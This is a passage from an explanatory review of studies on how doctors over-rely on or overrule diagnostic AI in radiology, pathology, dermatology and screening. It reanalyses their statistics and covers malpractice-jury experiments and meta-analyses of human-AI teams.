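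The closest existing test of the reply supports it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with written advice, and each participant got wrong advice on two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

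Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had written it, but whether it was labelled as AI advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore still follow its advice.

Gaube and colleagues also report that 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong, and describe these physicians as susceptible. However, each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. The published percentages imply that radiologists were right in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right on each case, 25% would get both wrong by chance, close to the 28% observed. For the other physicians, the same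 calculation gives about 39%, compared with the 42% observed. The study is therefore weak evidence that some doctors are consistently easier to mislead than others.

The study also doesn't settle the argument about chatbots. Participants read short advice in an online survey, and the results don't rule out a modest effect of the label. Relabelling a text also can't capture how chatbots and colleagues differ in practice. A colleague may sound unsure, and Gaube et al. note that doctors usually look at a case before they ask for a second opinion. An AI may comment on every case before the doctor has looked. So even if a mistake from either source were equally persuasive, a doctor could see far more mistakes from the AI.

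### Seven percent of what?

Planted errors can be unrealistic, so some researchers study the errors a real system makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumor cells. The participants worked first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with a cell detector that the researchers had trained on one of the study's three image collections. The detector was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

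The AI reduced the typical error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. The researchers also counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By that count, participants corrected 29 wrong judgements after correct AI output but abandoned 38 right ones after incorrect output. This difference could be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong AI advice overturned a participant's correct judgement in 38 of 560 assisted readings. The 560 include readings in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, where such an error was impossible, so 7% is not the share of correct judgements that the AI overturned.

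The paper doesn't report how often participants gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, which is the share that matters for safety, but its design allows a rough lower limit. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for no more than half of the 20 images, the 28 participants saw at most 280 wrong outputs. They gave up a right answer in at least 38 of those cases, or 14%. If the AI was wrong on only four images, the share would be at least 34%. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between readings rather than an effect of the AI.

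Half of the readings in each session had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make induced errors more common, as there were 19 in 280 assisted readings both with and without the countdown. It did seem to make them more serious, with answers an average of 27.8 points from the correct percentage with the countdown and 19.4 without. But with only 19 errors in each group and a wide spread, this difference could still be chance. The full set of readings provides better evidence. Participants moved 54% of the way towards the AI's answer under time pressure and 48% without it, a statistically significant difference.

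### Why experience may not expose a faulty AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors notice a bad system after seeing enough patients, using two experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians chose treatments rather than making diagnoses, but the study shows how a wrong label can persist despite evidence against it.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

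They treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" patients. The correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover but only 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because fewer of the "low" patients received the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would think the AI had been right. Comparing recoveries among only the treated patients would have shown that the labels were useless, but few people do this without being prompted. In the second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone, but the physicians didn't realize this and still trusted the labels.

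Something similar could happen in diagnosis. If the AI misses a cancer, doctors are less likely to biopsy it, and without a biopsy the AI will seem to have been right. The physicians in these experiments learned the outcome straight away, but a radiologist may never hear about a cancer that another hospital finds two years later.

### From planted errors to expected harm

An AI in use may be wrong much less often than those in these experiments, so a hospital can't apply their results directly. It needs to separate how often the AI is wrong from how much harm each mistake does. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of AI on accuracy is:

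change in accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *h*

- *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong.
- *g* is how much accuracy rises in cases where the AI is right.
- *h* is how much accuracy falls in cases where it is wrong.

Both *g* and *h* are differences from unassisted accuracy on the same kind of case, so a study needs an unassisted condition to measure them. The 60-point fall among the inexperienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues is an estimate of *g* + *h*, so using it as *h* would exaggerate the harm.

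The AI does more harm than good once *e* is above *g* / (*g* + *h*). The figures from Jabbour and colleagues give a rough example. With a gain of 4.4 points from the standard model and a loss of 11.3 from the biased one, the limit is 4.4 / 15.7, or 28%. Clinicians would be worse off on average if more than 28% of a hospital's cases got predictions like those of the biased model. (The standard model may also have made mistakes, so this isn't exactly the share of wrong predictions.)

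In screening, missed cancers and false alarms need separate calculations because they have different consequences and affect very different numbers of people. The example below considers missed cancers among 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer. To estimate the harm from AI errors, it uses the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI had missed.

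If 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 10% of cancers, as earlier evaluations of ImageChecker suggested it did, it will fail to mark 5 of the 50. Readers would find 71% of those 5 without AI (3.55 cancers) but 39% with it (1.95), so they would miss 1.6 more cancers per 10,000 women. To make up for this, the AI would have to help readers find 1.6 more of the 45 cancers it does mark, which would raise their sensitivity for those cancers by 3.6 percentage points.

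| Share of cancers the AI misses | Cancers it misses | Extra cancers readers miss as a result | Gain needed on the cancers it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 5 | 1.6 | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 10 | 3.2 | 8.0 points |
| 35% (as in the study) | 17.5 | 5.6 | 17.2 points |

The last row shows that if the study's own error rate were typical, the harm would be three and a half times as large as with a miss rate of 10%. PulmoFoundation's mistakes were rare, which also explains why it induced so few errors in the lung pathology trial.

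In the chatbot trial, physicians lost 14 points when half of the recommendations contained errors. By the same scaling, they would lose 2.8 points if only one in ten did and each error did as much harm. That loss is relative to a chatbot that makes no such errors, so the physicians could still be much better off than with no chatbot.

The effect of false alarms depends mostly on how many healthy people are screened. If an AI wrongly flags 10% of the 9,950 women without cancer, readers will see 995 false alarms. For each percentage point that a false flag adds to a woman's chance of recall, about ten more healthy women would be called back for tests. In the eye-tracking study the chance of recall fell, so false flags might even prevent some recalls, but the results for inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study suggest that this would not be true of every group of doctors.

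These estimates assume that the harm per mistake stays the same when an AI is used on ordinary patients. It could be smaller if the cancers that an AI misses in practice are so faint that readers would rarely have found them on their own. It could also be larger, because doctors who hardly ever see a system fail have more reason to trust it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect the software to miss. If an improved AI missed 5% of cancers instead of 10%, but greater trust in it made readers' sensitivity on the cancers it missed fall by 64 points instead of 32, readers would still miss an extra 1.6 cancers per 10,000 women because the AI hadn't flagged them.

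## What happens when the AI is right and the doctor overrules it

When a doctor rejects a correct AI answer, the patient gets the diagnosis they would have got without the software. While a false alarm can leave evidence such as an unnecessary biopsy, this failure is easy to overlook because it looks like any other missed diagnosis unless someone goes back and checks what the AI found.

### How often doctors switch, and how far they move

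Researchers often measure under-reliance by relative AI reliance, or how often a wrong reader switches after correct advice. Another measure is the *weight of advice*, which needs answers on a scale:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If a dermatologist rates a mole at 30 out of 100 for malignancy, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 35, the weight given to the AI is 0.1, because the dermatologist moved 5 of the 50 points between the two ratings. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its rating.

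In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used both measures with 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions, saw an AI rating and could then change their own. The researchers made the AI right on 19 images and wrong on 5, and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate. The average weight of advice was only about 0.1. In the 1,384 cases where a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched 139 times (10%).

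The dermatologists gave up right answers after wrong advice slightly more often, in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The scoring may explain some of the difference. A rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for every lesion, so a dermatologist who rated a malignant lesion 65 could become wrong by lowering the rating five points, while one who rated it 30 had to raise it to 61 to be counted right.

Other studies have found that doctors switch to the AI's answer more often. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can turn into cancer, with and without a system called Verit-AI. Roser's team reports that the endoscopists disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases, but the total used to calculate that percentage includes all the readings in which the endoscopist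 was right from the start. Of the 240 readings in which the endoscopist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the endoscopist's final diagnosis was still wrong in 154 (64%).

| Study | AI | Wrong first answers with a correct AI answer | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Simulated ratings | 1,384 | 10% |
| Roser and colleagues | Verit-AI | 240 | 36% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 178 | 48% |

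Agarwal's radiologists also changed their assessments too little, giving the AI's signal about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But doctors don't always resist the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an EfficientNet-B4 classifier's answers on the screen. In the 499 readings where the first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the second diagnosis matched the AI's 79% of the time.

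The AI in that study was 95% accurate, which gave the doctors good reason to follow it. The design may also have mattered, because the dermatologists had to abandon an answer they had given moments earlier, whereas the ear doctors saw the AI's answer before committing to a second diagnosis. Some of the ear doctors would also have changed their minds over three months without any AI.

### Not asked, not seen or not believed

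Doctors who keep their own diagnosis may never have consulted the AI, or may have missed its output on a crowded screen, so a low switching rate doesn't show that they considered the AI's answer and rejected it. In Qazi's trial of flawed chatbot advice, only about 70% of the physicians opened the recommendations.

Suppose an AI has the right answer in 100 cases that doctors got wrong. The doctors open its output in 70 of them, notice the relevant part in 50 and accept it in 25. The switching rate is 25%, but the doctors rejected only half of the answers they noticed. Teaching them to trust the AI would not help in the 50 cases where they didn't notice its answer, but a better display or an automatic alert might.

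Researchers can use logs to distinguish AI alerts that doctors rejected from alerts they never saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, reports on a "safety net" alert for mammograms. Among 260,739 examinations in the AI group, 3,959 triggered the alert, but it appeared on the screen in only 2,233. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of those, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They turned down 52% of the alerts that appeared. Counting the alerts that never appeared as rejections would have raised that figure to 73%.

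A doctor may not read an alert on the screen. Eye tracking can show whether the doctor looked at it, and researchers can also require the doctor to respond to every alert.

### A second reader who checks the first

Many screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), the first reader was either one of five radiologists or Breast-SlimView, a commercial AI system from Hera-MI. The first reader drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists were the second readers. They could confirm a box, dismiss it or add their own, and their decision was final.

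Each second reader reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, who had 95 cancers among them. The boxes looked the same whether they came from the AI or a radiologist. The researchers randomly chose the source and, separately, whether the second reader knew it.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
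| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first than when a human did, mainly because the AI raised so many false alarms, although the second readers removed many of them. After Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15).

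Doubling the odds of a correction less than doubles its frequency. If second readers had corrected 40% of the radiologists' mistakes, for example, an odds ratio of 2.14 would mean they corrected 59% of the AI's. The estimate also combines correct and incorrect first readings, and Sossavi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the AI's false alarms. Some of those were probably easy to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. They may therefore have corrected more of the AI's mistakes because those mistakes were more obvious, not because they were more suspicious of AI.

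Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had read first and 13.6% when they didn't, so knowing seemed to help. These percentages match 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, so they are shares of all readings, including those without an error to correct. They also combine AI and human first readers, so they don't isolate the effect of knowing that the boxes came from an AI.

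The second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings of cancer, all from the AI. If the AI made about half of the 316 correct first readings, that is roughly 8% of its correct findings. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

Dislike of AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the 13 dismissals, because six of them happened when the second reader didn't know the source of the finding. But two of the four second readers had used the software before and may have recognized its style. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to the tumor, or that false alarms elsewhere on the mammogram distracted the readers.

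The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and cancer was far more common than in real screening. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI.

### Cancers that screening panels dismissed

Larger studies suggest that panels of radiologists also discount AI findings. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and software from Lunit independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the outcomes of these discussions.

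| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Only one radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |

The panel recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, but found twice as many cancers. The panel seems to have relied too little on the AI, but the 22% cancer rate among the women it recalled on the AI's flag alone doesn't prove this, because the rate would also have been high if the panel had recalled every flagged woman who had cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. The answer depends on how many of the 1,800 women whose AI flags the panel dismissed had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists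 trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to investigate this once enough time had passed for missed cancers to appear.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers. The researchers already knew which of these women had been diagnosed with cancer in the 39 months after screening. They replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system (version 1.2), and 22 readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that needed arbitration.

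The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found before the next screening, and 52 at the next screening, about three years later. Following the AI could therefore have caught many of them earlier. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that the original screening missed. After arbitration, only 8% to 9% were still flagged, slightly more than the roughly 6% with two human readers.

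However, the AI had not always found the cancer. Experts had recorded its location for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of these women, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the pair was right to dismiss the mark even though the woman had cancer. For 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and for most of the rest, it had marked the cancer along with other areas.

### Why doctors turn down good advice

Perhaps the best-known explanation is *algorithm aversion*. In a 2015 paper of that name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

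Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice. They adjusted their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. The two findings are compatible because these participants had not watched the algorithm fail.

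Neither group was made up of doctors, and aversion after seeing errors only partly fits the results of the medical studies. The dermatologists in Küper's study didn't learn which AI ratings were wrong until the end, yet they barely changed their assessments in response to the AI. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, labelling advice as AI made no significant difference to doctors' accuracy. But radiologists can sometimes notice a mistake without feedback, and a box around an obviously harmless calcification could make them trust the next box less.

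Doctors may also overrule correct advice because of their expertise. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, discounted an algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result. In medicine, Roser's four experts switched to the AI's right answer in 28% of the cases they had first got wrong, compared with 38% for non-experts, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Küper and colleagues found that experience reduced reliance on the AI only slightly.

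Experts also have more reason to disagree with the AI, since they are less likely than other doctors to be wrong when they do. Yi's study of ear images allows a rough check. The AI was wrong on only 5 of the 100 images, so the three professors could have been right to reject its answer at most 15 times in total.

| Readers | Disagreements with the AI | Rejected the AI's answer | Most rejections that could have been right |
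|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 15 (20%) |
| 5 senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 25 (13%) |
| 5 junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 25 (11%) |

The professors' greater accuracy justified some of their extra resistance. Even so, at least 11 of their 26 rejections were of correct answers.

Doctors may also learn to ignore an AI that often raises false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 12 agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. In the British screening study, women whose cancers were wrongly dismissed by readers had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. This is only a correlation,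 and mammograms with many marks may be harder to read.

False alarms don't fully explain the results of ScreenTrustCAD either. The panel recalled far fewer of the women flagged by the AI alone than of those flagged by a single radiologist, even though the two groups were almost the same size and more cancers were found among the women the AI flagged. The AI's false alarms might still have been easier to recognize and dismiss.

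Most AI systems can't explain their results to a radiologist as a colleague could. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital, where AI tools helped to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. When the AI's result differed from their own, the radiologists became less certain and could not find out why. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the AI's results into account. They spent time working out what the tool might have responded to and compared that with what they could see. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's results rarely affected their decisions.

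This kind of fieldwork shows how doctors respond at work, but the researchers couldn't check how often the AI was right. Doctors also don't always reject an answer that comes without an explanation. The doctors in Yi's study saw only a diagnosis, without a confidence score or a heatmap, and usually adopted it. The endoscopists in Roser's study often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the AI beyond a sense that it "did not feel right".

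### When overruling is the right decision

A doctor who overrules a correct AI may still have judged the evidence well. Suppose an AI that is given only today's mammogram flags a spot with a 10% chance of being cancer. The radiologist also has a mammogram from six years ago showing the same spot unchanged. If an unchanged spot is ten times as common in women without cancer as in women with it, the odds of cancer fall from 1:9 to 1:90. A radiologist who dismisses 91 flags like this one will, on average, be right 90 times and miss one cancer.

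Google's system didn't use earlier mammograms, and the British readers knew this. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women with cancer whose AI flags they overruled, but for only about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Comparing the new images with older ones may have wrongly reassured the readers in some of those 93 cases. But the readers also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, out of 3,124 whom it had flagged.

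Altogether, the pairs of readers dismissed the AI's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 3.9% had cancer, compared with 20% of the women recalled in the AI arm. The readers were therefore good at telling which flags to dismiss, but they may still have dismissed too many or too few. Someone who thinks that finding one more cancer up to three years early justifies recalling 25 healthy women would want them to dismiss fewer.

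To tell whether doctors were right to overrule the AI, researchers need to follow up every patient whose AI flag a doctor dismissed, because those patients are less likely to have a biopsy that would reveal disease. They can then compare how common disease is among accepted and dismissed flags with the same AI score. A lower rate among the dismissed flags means the doctors knew something the score didn't capture, while an equal rate means their choices were no better than chance.

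A randomized study could give the earlier images to only half the readers. If those readers dismissed more false alarms without dismissing more cancers, the extra information would justify overruling the AI. Extra information can't explain why the dermatologists in Küper's study overruled the AI, because they saw only the image it had supposedly judged.

### How a jury might see it

Juries in malpractice cases judge a decision after someone has been harmed, so they would see the one missed cancer and not the 90 correct dismissals. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, November 2026) reported on research into how this could affect doctors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

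Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public decided whether a radiologist was liable in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

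| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist had missed. Disclosing the AI's error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it, perhaps because people otherwise assume that AI is always right.

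The participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Bettelheim also reports that there are few legal precedents. The radiologist missed something in every version, so the study doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who made a mistake by following an AI.

Jurors may judge the same error differently depending on when the radiologist used the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented the brain bleed case to 282 people, always with an AI that had found the bleed. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output in view, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

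Patients may react much as jurors do. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online experiment about lung screening, 63% of participants would have followed the advice of a radiologist who worked without AI, compared with only 48% for a radiologist who judged the scan less worrying than the AI did.

These pressures mainly push doctors to act on AI warnings. A radiologist may be sued for dismissing a true warning, but acting on a false one usually leads only to extra tests. Bernstein fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, and the American Medical Association has called for laws to shield doctors when AI products harm patients. If the British readers had accepted every AI flag for fear of being sued, they would have recalled the 93 women who had cancer and another 2,307 who did not.

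## Why doctor and AI together can do worse than the AI alone

When doctors overrule an AI, they sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one. If they introduce more errors than they correct, the AI alone would be more accurate than the doctor and AI together. This can be true even when doctors are more accurate with the AI than without it.

### The condition for beating the AI alone

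The earlier 100-case example shows when a doctor and AI together do worse than the AI alone. If the doctor keeps any answer that the AI shares, only the cases where one of them is right and the other is wrong can make a difference.

Suppose only the AI is right in *b* cases and only the doctor is right in *c* cases. The doctor accepts the AI's answer in a share *s* of the *b* cases and keeps their own answer in a share *k* of the *c* cases. Across both groups, the AI alone gets *b* cases right, and the doctor with AI gets *s* × *b* + *k* × *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

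assisted score − AI's score = *k* × *c* − (1 − *s*) × *b*

Here *k* × *c* is the number of AI errors the doctor avoids, and (1 − *s*) × *b* is the number of correct AI answers the doctor rejects. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if the first number is larger than the second.

In the example, *b* is 15 and *c* is 10. The doctor avoids 6 AI errors but rejects 7.5 correct answers. To match the AI, the doctor would have to accept 9 of the 15 correct answers instead of 7.5.

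The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because a better AI makes fewer errors for the doctor to avoid and gives more correct answers for the doctor to reject. In the table, only the AI's accuracy changes. The doctor still scores 80 unassisted, with *s* at 50% and *k* at 60%, and two-thirds of the AI's errors are still on cases the doctor would get right.

| AI alone | AI errors avoided | Correct AI answers rejected | Doctor with AI | *s* needed to match the AI |
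|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 79.2 | 14% |
| 80 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 81.3 | 40% |
| 85 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 83.5 | 60% |
| 90 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 85.7 | 76% |
| 95 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 87.8 | 89% |
| 99 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 89.6 | 98% |

Each improvement in the AI raises this doctor's score, but it raises the AI's own score more. The doctor and AI together do better than either alone only when the AI scores between about 77% and 82%, close to the doctor's 80%. Real doctors may trust an AI more as it gets better, which would narrow the gap between the pair and the AI alone. But to match a 99% accurate AI, they would have to accept almost every correct answer it gave.

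In the lung pathology trial of PulmoFoundation, the pathologists avoided at most 27 of the AI's 120 errors, while their overall accuracy implies that they rejected more than 300 of its correct answers.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Most were outside medicine, but at least 20 were medical, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as doctors usually do.

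| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did the tasks better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

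Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. People judging the reviews were about 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI. That was 4 percentage points below the AI alone, because they rejected its correct answers more often than they avoided its errors. With the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with AI, which was 17 points above the AI alone because they avoided more of its errors than they rejected correct answers.

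Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern doesn't prove it. In the table for the 100-case example, the doctor's willingness to accept or resist the AI's answers stays the same, and the pair goes from more accurate than the AI to less accurate only because the AI improves.

The average is also a poor guide to how any particular pair will do, because results varied enormously between experiments, partly due to the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as text or an image, pairs did slightly better (+0.19), though this could be due to chance. Classifying a scan is clearly the first kind of task, but writing a list of possible diagnoses has elements of both.

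Few of these experiments used today's kind of chatbot. The same researchers have since built an automated review of studies on generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report results from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the difference to −0.20, which was still significant.

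The newer review gives less support to the encouraging part of the 2024 result. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. The review's reliability also depends on the AI agents that compiled it. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 83% of the full-text decisions about which papers to include.

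### Physicians working with AMIE

The pathology trial used a specialized image model. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnostic reasoning, and 302 written diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the study's 20 physicians read each case and listed possible diagnoses without help. They were then randomly assigned to different kinds of help for revising their lists. One used search engines and other standard resources, and the other could also use AMIE.

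| Who made the list | Right diagnosis listed first | Right diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unassisted | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped physicians get the right diagnosis onto their lists more than search did. Physicians using AMIE added the right diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11, while those using search added it to 37 and dropped it from 12. Those counts imply that the AMIE group's lists started about 5 points behind, so the final difference of 7 points may understate AMIE's benefit. But physicians wrote slightly longer lists with AMIE, which gave them more chances to include the right diagnosis, and they were hardly more likely to put it first.

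AMIE alone still did better than the physicians who used it, listing the right diagnosis among its top ten in about 22 more cases. It did so without the images and tables that the physicians could see. However, the physicians typically asked it only two short questions per case, so they may not have seen every diagnosis it listed when working alone.

The table below compares this result with four others. The GPT-4 figures come from the trial of management decisions described earlier, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports that trial's score for the AI alone. Scores are percentages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

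| AI and task | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI | AI's lead over doctors without AI | Doctors with AI minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartUrgences, fractures in children | 83.4 | 74.8 | 90.7 | −8.6 | +15.9 |
| GPT-4, management decisions | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | +8.0 | −0.7 |
| PulmoFoundation, lung pathology | 83.2 | 97.7 | 91.7 | +14.5 | −6.0 |
| AMIE, right diagnosis in top ten | 44.5 | 59.1 | 51.8 | +14.6 | −7.3 |
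| GPT-5, kidney disease | 37.2 | 77.1 | 57.5 | +39.9 | −19.6 |

In these five studies, the larger the AI's lead over doctors working without it, the further doctors using it fell short of the AI alone. The studies are illustrations rather than a systematic sample, and their scores measure different things. The relationship also varies. In the Pakistani trial of GPT-4o, the AI's lead was about as large as GPT-5's in the kidney trial, but the doctors, who had all been trained to use language models, finished only 11.5 points behind it.

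### A stronger model tested without doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) presents the best-known evidence that a language model can outperform physicians. It describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, which newer models have since replaced.

One experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses using the information available at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists and could almost never tell which came from the model. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

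| Stage | o1 alone | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

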